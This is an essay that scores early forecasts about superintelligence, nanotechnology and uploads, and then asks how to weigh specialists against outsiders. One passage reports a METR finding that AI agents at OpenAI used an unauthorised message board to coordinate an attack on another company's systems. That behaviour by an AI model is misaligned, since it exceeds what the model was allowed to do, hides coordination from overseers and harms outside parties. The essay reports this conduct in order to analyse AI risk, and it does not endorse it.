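| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power to match a human brain in a supercomputer by 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030 | Right, if his estimate for the brain is right |
| Vinge, 1993 | Superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI by about 2033 | Open |
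| Yudkowsky, 2001 | AI beyond the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |

No machine is yet far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, but AI systems have passed people at some of it. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Anthropic's Claude models rewrite a program to run as fast as possible. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. By April 2026 the best Claude model was making it about 52 times faster. Anthropic also found that Claude was still well behind people at choosing which problems to work on. Vinge's forecast has four years left and Bostrom's about seven, and neither looks far-fetched now.

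Vinge gave two timelines for superhuman intelligence. In his summary, he wrote that the means to create it would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. In the text, he wrote that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He added this range because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. A strict scorer could mark the first prediction wrong and consider the second still open.

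Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the design of more complex chips. The world would have very powerful computers, but none would "wake up". Around 2005, individual processors did stop getting much faster, but manufacturers responded by running many of them side by side, and total computing power kept growing.

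Moravec's hardware dates were, if anything, cautious. He put the brain at about 10 trillion operations a second. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, and graphics cards costing less than $1,000 did so in the late 2010s. Intelligent machines did not follow automatically, partly because training a modern AI system takes far more computing than running a brain. On Moravec's estimate, a brain that works for twenty years performs about

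10¹³ per second × 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 6 × 10²¹ operations

According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A model close to that limit would have used about 16,000 times as many operations as the brain does in twenty years. Moravec had estimated the hardware needed to run a mind, but the method that eventually worked needed much more computation to produce one.

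### The route to today's AI

Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought or both. Much of his 1965 paper is about how groups of neurons might store meanings and memories. He also guessed that the machine would be a very large artificial neural network, which was remarkable for 1965. But engineers built today's networks without the understanding he thought they would need.

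They did it by training networks on human writing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) distinguishes two stages of this training. In the first, a model learns to predict text, and engineers measure its prediction error, called "loss". In the second, they reward it for things like solving science problems, writing code and being helpful and honest.

The early thinkers who wrote about machines' goals hardly considered a machine trained on human text. Yudkowsky thought human values were too complicated to write down as a list of rules. A language model learns about them in detail from its training text, so nobody has to write the list. This deals with only part of the problem, because Yudkowsky's main worry was that a machine would understand what people wanted and not care.

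The early thinkers also tended to be wrong about who would build advanced AI. Large companies with thousands of staff and enormous data centres built the systems that worked. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", built by a small team with a few deep insights and not much computing power. His own institute had tried something similar. In 2001 it started a programming language called Flare, which, according to its documentation, would solve problems that no other language realistically could. In 2005 he still thought that a better theory of AI might let the project get by with a handful of brilliant people.

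When Hanson pressed him in their debate about how large a jump he had in mind, Yudkowsky suggested that once the AI had nanotechnology, economic output might plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel thinks a claim this extreme needed much stronger support than Yudkowsky gave it. One of Yudkowsky's reasons was that a person's genetic information fits into less than a gigabyte, so the design of a mind can't be very long. This is partly right, since the code that defines a neural network is fairly short. But filling the network with knowledge takes a vast amount of text and computing, and Hanson had argued that Yudkowsky underrated both computing and accumulated knowledge.

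Hanson did not foresee deep learning either. He spent years working out the economics of uploads, but nobody can upload even a worm's brain, and AI systems developed largely without brain scans now do skilled work.

McCarthy thought AI lacked ideas, while Moravec thought it lacked hardware. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Radar Digital gives an example from his figures, in which three successive Claude models had almost the same loss after the first stage of training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, so the gains came from what engineers did afterwards. This favours McCarthy's view, but Kaplan still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which of their ideas work.

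### Machines that help to design machines

Good's central prediction was that intelligent machines would design better ones. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase, and the typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

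Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also looked for signs of judgement in its models. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the human had done badly, but the improvement is still informative.

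In another experiment, Claude agents worked on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic says its systems cannot yet design their own successors without people.

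The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusual access to internal data. According to Cotra's summary of the findings, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI doing AI research probably explains most of the extra speed today. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as about 1.3 to 3 times.

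Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Better models come from better algorithms and from larger training runs, and faster researchers help only with the algorithms. Algorithms must therefore be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and computing matter equally,

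speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

If computing stays the same, a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Cotra raises this to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times. Cotra writes that if the process reinforces itself, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

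Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. At least two other explanations would make the speed-up less dramatic.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes part of the acceleration to extra computing, since a company whose researchers suddenly get faster has good reason to give them more computers. In the model he uses, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so ten times as much labour multiplies the rate of progress by about 3.5, while ten times as much of both multiplies it by ten. After allowing for the extra computers, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, where METR had attributed about 80%.

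The other explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In 2024 OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast, after the company started using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, notes that Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. It might be the same jump, a year late. Nobody credited AI coding assistants with OpenAI's jump, because the assistants were not good enough in 2024.

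The choice of measure also matters. Radar Digital cites a METR estimate that loss at OpenAI has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, with no matching jump in scores on tests of ability. Good's critics had the same difficulty with chess ratings, where the strength of the feedback depended on the unit.

The prediction that AI would help to build AI was right. It is still unclear whether the feedback is strong enough for an intelligence explosion, since a single jump can look much like the start of one for a year or so. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, has asked AI companies to publish data that would help settle the question. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. If much of the recent progress comes from such algorithms, it depends on ever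 larger computers, and better software could not sustain an explosion by itself. Davidson guesses that the effect is small, but only the companies have the data to check.

### The untested part of the extinction argument

Some behaviour the early thinkers predicted has also appeared. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents at OpenAI used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on another company's systems. This fits Omohundro's claim that a capable system will treat barriers as problems to solve.

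The rest of the argument concerns machines that do not exist yet, with lasting aims of their own and much more capability than the people overseeing them. Nobody knows whether people could stop such a machine, or whether it would kill them if they couldn't. An AI that gets round a restriction to finish its task shows that restrictions can fail, but the step from there to human extinction still rests on reasoning. Kaplan, whose company builds some of the most capable systems, cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid self-improvement without human oversight.

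It is tempting to count humanity's survival as a point for the sceptics. But people can never look back on a correct forecast of extinction, and a modest forecast is hard to refute. Bostrom gave no date when he put existential risk at 25% or more in 2002. Suppose he had meant 25%, spread evenly over a century. The chance of surviving the first 24 years would then be

0.75^(24/100) ≈ 0.93

If there were no risk, the probability of 24 years without an existential catastrophe would be 1. Those years are only weak evidence about the risk, because someone who thought these two views equally likely in 2002 should now be about 52% confident that there is no risk.

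### Nanotechnology after its deadlines

In an essay last revised in 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He believed Drexler's rough date at the time was 2013. Both dates passed without an assembler, and nobody has since built the dry, diamond-making factory described in *Nanosystems*.

Yudkowsky's evidence was mostly sound. Machines could already make any DNA sequence, and therefore almost any protein, and other machines could position single atoms. He thought that 100 kilobytes of information from the future, describing the right protein, would be enough to give people nanotechnology overnight. He may have been right, but nobody had that information. He also mentioned a graph of the smallest things people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms around 2035. He set the graph aside because recent experiments seemed to have overtaken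 it, but it would have been a better guide than they were.

Atomically precise construction exists on a small scale. In 2012 an Australian-led team made a transistor whose active part was a single phosphorus atom, using a scanning tunnelling microscope to prepare the silicon. These methods are still far too slow for factory production.

Work with biological molecules has gone much further. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a long strand of DNA into shapes of his choice by adding about two hundred short strands that pinned it in place. Researchers have since made DNA boxes that open in response to a chemical signal and DNA "walkers" that carry molecules along a track. These machines are soft and work in water, and they have little in common with an assembler. Protein design, the first step in Drexler's 1981 plan, has become a successful science, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry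 for it.

Drexler was therefore right that people would learn to design proteins and that this was important, but wrong about how quickly the later steps would follow, if they follow at all. The missed dates do not show that assemblers are impossible. Nor are they evidence about what mature nanotechnology would do to the world, so Bostrom's ranking of its misuse as first among the sudden disasters remains untested. But anyone who used that ranking in 2002 to decide which danger to prepare for first would have spent the next 24 years on a technology that does not yet exist.

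Yudkowsky's mistake about when nanotechnology would arrive led him to try to build superintelligence as fast as possible. He thought nanotechnology would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first. As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky later came to think superintelligence was the more dangerous technology.

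### Worms, flies and uploads

Emulation has produced the clearest failures, because its supporters sometimes made specific predictions. The best example is David Dalrymple's forecast that the problem of emulating the worm would be solved by 2020. He planned to use light to switch a living worm's neurons on and off many thousands of times and record what happened. His method was sensible, but he expected the tools too soon. According to Asterisk, faster microscopes and brighter fluorescent proteins became available only in the years after he gave up in 2012.

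Zanichelli and colleagues say that a brain emulation must, at minimum, include nearly all of the neurons, follow an accurate map of their synapses, distinguish between cell types, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

In 1989 Ralph Merkle thought a complete map of the human brain was a few decades away. The largest detailed map of human brain tissue so far covers one cubic millimetre, or about 0.00007% of the brain. Nobody has recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron, in any species. The closest attempt covers about 80% of a young zebrafish's brain, usually too slowly to catch individual signals.

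Computing has also fallen behind the most optimistic schedule. Sandberg and Bostrom's faster trend implied that $1 million would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2019, enough to emulate a brain at the level of neurons and synapses. The first supercomputer to pass that speed on the standard test arrived in 2022 and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that a human-scale simulation needs about 10¹⁹ operations a second, and think that memory and the connections between processors limit it more than raw speed does.

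Brain mapping has been the success. In September 2026, Google, the research campus HHMI Janelia and their partners released a map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*). The map includes the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so programmers can connect a simulated brain to a simulated body.

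Within days, social media was full of virtual flies that played video games and traded cryptocurrency, and some people worried that the flies might be suffering. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations and concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly. The fly that appeared to play Beat Saber, a rhythm game, had been trained on a single song and hardly used what it "saw". In other cases, programmers had added a flexible learning system on top of the map, and this system could have done the task with almost any wiring.

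In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a more serious model from an earlier map of a fly's brain. The map gave the number of synapses between each pair of neurons, but not their strength or speed, so they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and multiplied every connection by one constant, which they found by trial and error. When they activated the neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. This is impressive for such a crude model, and suggests that wiring determines more of a fly's behaviour than some critics expected. But brains differ little from fly to fly. In mammals, learning plays a larger role, so a similar shortcut would probably miss what makes one person different from another.

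### Keeping score fairly

Choosing which predictions to cite is the easiest way to make a forecaster look foolish or brilliant. Out of a hundred predictions, a critic can find twenty mistakes by a forecaster who got eighty right, and an admirer can find ten successes by one who got ninety wrong.

Garfinkel calls his own examples "cherry-picked" and says that a complete review would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote about nanotechnology, and Garfinkel admits that it might be unfair to bring up that early belief. He includes it because it closely resembled Yudkowsky's later view of AI, a near-certainty of doom that few others shared. Garfinkel himself thinks AI risk deserves extremely serious attention, so he has no obvious wish to discredit the subject.

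One reader of Garfinkel's post objected that it listed only Yudkowsky's failures, although its title was about how far to defer to him. Some of the examples were also very old, but Garfinkel replied that old forecasts are easier to score because time has removed much of the ambiguity. He later wrote that in a second version he would either drop his overall claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. His examples show that Yudkowsky was sometimes badly overconfident, but they cannot show how often this happened.

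A fair score also has to take confidence into account. One common method, the Brier score, is

(p − o)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. If Good's "more probable than not" meant 55%, his failure costs him 0.30. If Dalrymple's "Extremely Surprised" meant that he was 95% sure, his costs 0.90. Both were wrong, but Good had left himself more room for doubt. The method does not work at all on Merkle's "few decades" or on any forecast without a date.

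Larger studies avoid some of the problems with picking examples. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Expert predictions contradicted one another and looked no different from non-expert predictions or from ones that had already failed. The most common forecast was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. The evidence is unlikely to have supported that same range whatever the year. Forecasters may have favoured it because it is close enough to be exciting but far enough away that they might retire first.

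Studies of futurists in general reach different conclusions, partly because their authors grade differently. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky looked at how old predictions by three science-fiction writers had been scored and thought the record was fine overall, with Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke doing much better than Robert Heinlein. The software engineer Dan Luu graded several famous futurists and found most of them very inaccurate. Those who did better in his review usually knew a particular field in detail, while those who applied one big idea to everything did badly. By this standard, a general faith in accelerating technology is a poor basis for prediction, and Moravec's patient work on the retina and the price of computing deserves more respect.

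People also tend to forget that many of the early thinkers they remember for AI expected medicine to end ageing, thought cryonics might work and hoped to settle space. Nobody has revived a frozen person or lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill, with whom Drexler later worked, thought that 10,000 people could be living in an orbital colony by 1988. Small crews have taken turns on space stations since then, but nobody has settled in space.

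Together with superintelligence, assemblers and uploads, these make six hopes, and only AI has come anywhere near what its supporters expected. That should lower anyone's opinion of the group's general judgement about technology. It is less damaging to their arguments about AI, which did not depend on frozen bodies or space colonies. Some in the group were also less certain than others. A 1998 *FAQ* for transhumanists says that many of them, "but by no means all", expected superintelligence in the first half of this century.

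### The sceptics' record

Judged by the same rules, the sceptics also have a mixed record. None of the eighty AI experts who answered Etzioni's survey in 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. Most thought it was more than 25 years away, which can't be confirmed before 2041, although many people now expect it much sooner. A quarter answered "never", which can be disproved but not confirmed, because superintelligence could always arrive later.

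Etzioni's list of warning signs has proved a useful test, though perhaps not in the way he hoped, because most of the signs have now appeared. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities. Language models have passed short versions of the Turing test. In the experiment on weak supervisors, Claude's agents proposed their own hypotheses, which comes close to a program that formulates its own learning problems. AI doctors are harder to judge, because many people ask AI for medical advice but human doctors still treat them.

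The AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" is harder to score, because its report gave no probability and no date. The panel was right that an intelligence explosion was not imminent in 2009, but its remark about disappointing progress came three years before neural networks began to transform the field. Lance Fortnow's claim that human reasoning was beyond any computer has fared worse, because AI now does work that it would be odd not to call reasoning. In one case that Anthropic describes, Claude traced a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs by testing one setting at a time, and finished in two hours what would normally take two or three days.

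People who take the danger seriously have also underestimated AI. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central estimate was a factor of about two.

Smalley's prediction about nanotechnology has held so far, since no one has built an assembler. However, he claimed that assemblers were impossible, and forty years without one shows only that they are difficult. The neuroscientists who doubted emulation did better because they said what was missing. They argued that a map of the wiring would not reveal how strongly neurons affect each other or how an animal learns. The wiring maps of the worm and the fly could each have proved them wrong, but both confirmed the argument.

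Being right about dates is also easier for a sceptic. In 2000, a sceptic could have predicted that by 2025 there would be no superintelligence, assemblers, uploads, revived cryonics patients, end to ageing or space colonies, and would have been right about all six. No enthusiast could have matched that record, but the sceptic's predictions would have given no hint that one of the six was getting close.

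## Whose judgement to trust when specialists and outsiders disagree

The early thinkers and the sceptics both made enough bad forecasts that nobody should pick a side and believe everything it says. But few readers can check a chemical reaction or a model of a neuron, so they eventually have to take someone's word. The usual advice is to trust the specialist, but this works only if the specialist would have reacted differently had the claim been true.

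### When a dismissal is evidence

Bayes' rule applies to a specialist's rejection of a claim just as it does to a convincing argument:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(dismissal|claim true) / P(dismissal|claim false)

If you give a strange claim a 10% chance and a specialist then dismisses it, your new estimate should depend a great deal on how the specialist reached that verdict.

| How the specialist judged | Dismisses true claims | Dismisses false claims | Your estimate afterwards |
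|---|---|---|---|
| Examined the argument | 20% | 90% | 2.4% |
| Relied on experience in a neighbouring subject | 50% | 80% | 6.5% |
| Judged the claim by the people who make it | 95% | 95% | 10% |

In the bottom row, a specialist's dismissal is not evidence against the claim, however eminent the specialist, because they would have dismissed a true claim from the same people too. If a hundred chemists repeat the opinion of the one who read the book, their agreement provides little more evidence than that one chemist's opinion.

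In the dispute over nanotechnology, the National Research Council's committee examined Drexler's technical arguments, while Smalley never addressed the calculations in *Nanosystems*, so the committee's cautious verdict deserves more weight than Smalley's confident one. Stan Williams kept the word "nanotechnology" out of his laboratory's name because of Drexler's reputation, so his choice is not evidence about the chemistry.

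Specialists deserve extra trust only when their experience bears on the disputed step. Neuroscientists who doubted brain emulation clearly had relevant experience, because the question was whether a wiring diagram reveals what neurons do, and they study that for a living. AI researchers' experience was less relevant. Someone who builds speech recognisers knows what current programs can't do, but predicting what programs will do in thirty years is a different skill, which researchers get little chance to practise. The AAAI panel was calm in 2009 largely because of what its members knew about the programs of the time.

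### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

Huw Price, the philosopher who coined "reputation trap", also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He recalls telling a colleague in 2012 that some of the subjects they wanted the centre to study were regarded as "a bit flakey". *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022) explains the trap using cold fusion, a subject with a much worse reputation.

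On 23 March 1989, the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a University of Utah press conference that they had produced nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water between electrodes of palladium and platinum. If they were right, they had found a new source of cheap, clean energy. Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed.

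David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist with friends on both sides, thought the matter was effectively over by 1 May, when two of his colleagues attacked the work at a meeting of the American Physical Society. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) puts the end somewhat later. In October 1989 the physicist Edward Teller was still telling a workshop that the research should continue "primarily for the sake of pure science". A largely negative report from the US Department of Energy followed in November.

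One of Goodstein's friends, the Italian physicist Francesco Scaramuzzi, kept working on cold fusion. In December 1993 he told the physics faculty in Rome that new experiments had answered the main criticisms of the original work: that hot spots in the liquid could have distorted the measurements, that the heat might have come from stored chemical energy, and that there had been too few control experiments. He also said that excess heat appeared almost every time once the palladium held more than 85 atoms of deuterium (heavy hydrogen) for every 100 of its own, which might explain why the effect came and went. The audience listened politely, but Goodstein thought they left feeling, at most, some sadness that such a good scientist was still obsessed with the subject.

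Price describes a trap in which scientists avoid cold fusion for fear of damaging their reputations, and the people already working on it can't argue their way out because they have lost theirs. He also thinks the reasoning is circular. Scientists ignore new results because they consider cold fusion pseudoscience, and they consider it pseudoscience because other laboratories failed to reproduce it in 1989. *Cold fusion*, a letter in Fleischmann's defence, adds that journal editors set an unusually high bar for papers on the subject, so most scientists never saw the positive results.

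Goodstein also noticed that people who feel besieged avoid criticising one another, since any criticism may help their enemies. Bad experiments then go unchallenged and, in his words, "crackpots flourish". A reputation trap therefore deprives the public of good information, because outsiders won't look at the evidence and insiders won't say which parts of it are poor.

### Price's bet

Price's own experience illustrates how hard it is to judge such a field. In 2011 a physicist friend joked about two claims from Italy that seemed to break the laws of physics. A respected research team had apparently measured neutrinos travelling faster than light, and Andrea Rossi, an engineer with a chequered past, said he had a working cold fusion reactor. The friend thought the neutrino claim more likely to be true because of who had made the measurement. Price thought Rossi's was more likely, because faster-than-light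 neutrinos would overturn relativity, while he knew of no law that ruled out an undiscovered way to release nuclear energy at low temperatures. They bet a dinner on it and agreed to split the bill if both claims were false.

The neutrino result soon turned out to be an error caused by a loose optical cable. Rossi's device seemed to do better. Swedish and Italian physicists tested it twice and reported far more heat than chemistry could explain. Late in 2015 Price wrote that fraud and error both seemed increasingly unlikely, and that the whole field would probably be mainstream soon. Then Rossi's financial backers refused to pay an $89 million success fee, and he sued them. They settled in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm that November and came away with little confidence in the device.

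In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)*, the biologist Jerry Coyne (2015) had already told Price that he was being too generous. Many laboratories had tried and failed to repeat the 1989 experiment, and nobody had detected the gamma rays that such a reaction should give off. Coyne also cited the physicist Ethan Siegel, who had pointed out that Rossi himself loaded and removed the fuel during a supposedly independent test of his device. Coyne added that there are vastly more cranks than neglected scientists who, like Galileo, turn out to be right.

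Coyne's best argument against the trap is that whoever confirmed cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize, so scientists have every reason to try. This is probably true of a professor with a permanent post and a spare laboratory, but a young researcher would damage their career immediately and win the prize only if they succeeded. Coyne's weakest argument concerned the religious foundation that had paid for Price's work. The foundation's motives are not evidence about whether cold fusion works, so they gave readers no good reason to dismiss Price.

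Price concedes that reputation traps usually serve science well, but he objects to them where a mistaken dismissal would do far more harm than a wasted investigation. He and Coyne can both be right. If 98 of every 100 disreputable ideas are false, a scientist who ignores them all will be right about 98 and miss the two that are true.

According to Messinger and colleagues, cold fusion has recently had a modest revival, with government funding in the United States and the European Union. Some of them work in the field, and they call their history "partial" in both senses. The funding suggests that a subject can escape the trap, though a grant to investigate a claim doesn't make it true.

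### Why careers favour cautious problems

Scientists who don't fear disgrace may also avoid studying strange dangers because other problems are better for their careers. Adrian Currie's *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* distinguishes "cold" searches, in which people work methodically through possibilities close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. Nearly everyone asked what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7 says 9. A hotter searcher might try 11, because the numbers could be 1 followed by the odd primes, or 2, because they could be the decimal digits of 359/2645.

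Currie argues that the incentives of modern science reward cold searches, which work methodically near existing knowledge. This suits most research, since the next answer is usually close to the last one. But existential risks from new technology are complex, improbable and more or less unprecedented, so he thinks cold searches are likely to miss them.

Hot searching has a drawback, which Currie illustrates with a model borrowed from gambling. A player faces two levers and doesn't know which pays better. A player who settles early on the lever that has done best so far may be stuck with the worse one for good, but one who keeps trying both wastes turns. A community can avoid this problem without making any of its members bolder if it has groups of cautious people who start from very different assumptions, because together they will explore many possibilities.

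He admits that his account doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. By his definition, a crank may be extremely creative. The incentives he describes give a reason to expect specialists to overlook some real dangers, but they don't show which of the dangers outsiders warn about are real.

### Reluctance to warn

Even a specialist who has found a real danger may keep quiet about it. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) ran ten studies with 5,342 participants on whether people would warn society about unlikely but very large natural, technological and financial risks. The studies included American and Chinese samples, as well as local policymakers, legal experts and AI researchers.

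The main result was that people were reluctant to warn because they expected that, if nothing happened, others would see them as alarmist and blame them for wasting society's resources. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning, and when the risk was speculative and lacked objective evidence. Both conditions fit the early thinkers' situation well.

The fear of blame is reasonable. Imagine an expert who warns of a different danger every year for twenty years, and correctly gives each a 1% chance. The probability that none of them happens is

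0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

The expert has made no mistakes but will most likely look like a crank. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. Anonymity would protect the expert, but the public could no longer check whether the expert had been right before or stood to gain from the warning.

These findings make specialists' silence weaker evidence of safety. If speaking up can damage people's reputations, many of the warnings will come from people with little standing in the field, or from people whose own circle admires them for speaking up.

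The researchers who study this problem have a stake in it. Price and Currie both worked at the Cambridge centre, and Caviola's institute in Oxford also publishes papers on existential catastrophe. People whose colleagues issue warnings have an interest in explaining why nobody listens, so those who believe the warnings deserve as much scrutiny as their critics.

### The same questions for the believers

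Much of the later work on existential risk developed within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some of its strongest critics were insiders. *Democratising Risk* (2021), by Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of the Cambridge centre, argued that the methods for studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger.

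Cremer and Kemp objected most to what they called the techno-utopian approach, which measures a catastrophe by how much future value it destroys. In the published version of their paper (2024), they say that this approach does not represent most people's values and that it suits elites who are adding to the risk. The same complaint could be made about Bostrom's transhumanist categories of 2002.

Funding for existential-risk research came from very few people. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had set up Open Philanthropy. By Cremer and Kemp's count, it had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for global catastrophic risks by December 2021. Not all of the AI money went to existential risk, but researchers who lost Open Philanthropy's confidence would have had few other sources of funding.

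Cremer (2021), in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, reported that the paper she co-wrote went through 28 versions before publication. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to disagree. Some senior scholars tried to stop it, largely because they feared it would offend funders. Other people thanked Cremer and her co-author privately but did not want their names connected with the argument. Cremer did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

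Several funders replied in the discussion. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, apologized and offered to pay for more criticism of the movement's ideas. Another grant-maker promised that the paper would not count against its authors. A third replied that whoever had predicted trouble did not speak for Open Philanthropy. These were good answers, but they were easy to give. People who depend on one source of money may keep quiet even if no one has threatened them, and the scholars who gave Cremer this advice presumably knew the field well.

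Other readers thought the paper was not very good. One complained that it asserted its case more often than it argued it, tried to cover too much, and ignored well-known replies. For example, it did not discuss how a democratic process could include people who have not been born. The same reader asked whether the threat to funding was real or imagined, and said that a field should be free to stop paying for bad arguments. That is fair in principle, but the people deciding which arguments are bad would include those whose ideas were under attack.

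In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community recruits and teaches, looking at its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and reads the community's safety papers in the evening. At each stage, the same body of ideas shapes the student's friendships, career advice and standard of good research. The cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried sped this up in 2022 by funding many of the community's projects before his exchange went bankrupt.

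None of this shows that the community is wrong, since chemistry departments also have clubs, career advice and prizes. But agreement among its members is weaker evidence that they are right, because they learned the arguments from the same few writers. The paper drew three comments on LessWrong, one of the community's main forums, including a complaint that the introduction never stated a main point. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that building a separate intellectual world freed these researchers from academia's baggage and perhaps deprived them of some of its strengths.

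The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the historian of the field Émile Torres are far more hostile. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper named after seven movements including transhumanism, extropianism and effective altruism, they trace the desire to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the old prejudices survive among the people building it, and that these people use words like "safety" to escape accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because people can test those properly.

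Bostrom's 1996 message about race shows that Gebru and Torres's charge is not baseless. But an idea's origins are poor evidence about whether it is true. Good's argument about machines that design machines would be just as strong or weak if he had held repellent views. The label also groups people rushing to build such machines with people who want to stop them, some of whom agree with Gebru and Torres about what not to build. Their criticism is much more useful for deciding whom to trust with power than for estimating a probability.

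### Does knowledge bring concern?

People who believe AI poses an existential risk often say that AI experts who dismiss it haven't read the arguments. Severin Field tested this claim in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 people, mostly academics who had published on machine learning. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

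Many respondents did not know the safety terms. For instance, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew nothing about it beyond the name. The term refers to the tendency, which Omohundro described, of machines with different goals to seek the same things, such as survival. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such terms. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

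Field concludes that some scepticism may come from ignorance of the research, but the correlations are weak. Knowing the term "instrumental convergence" had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Respondents could also know the idea without knowing the term. Few knew the term, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation and control would emerge in advanced AI.

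The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI read about it. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely to believe in it for the same reason. The sample makes this a serious possibility, because about 9% of respondents were safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme that also supported the survey. The safety researchers rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at an average of 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

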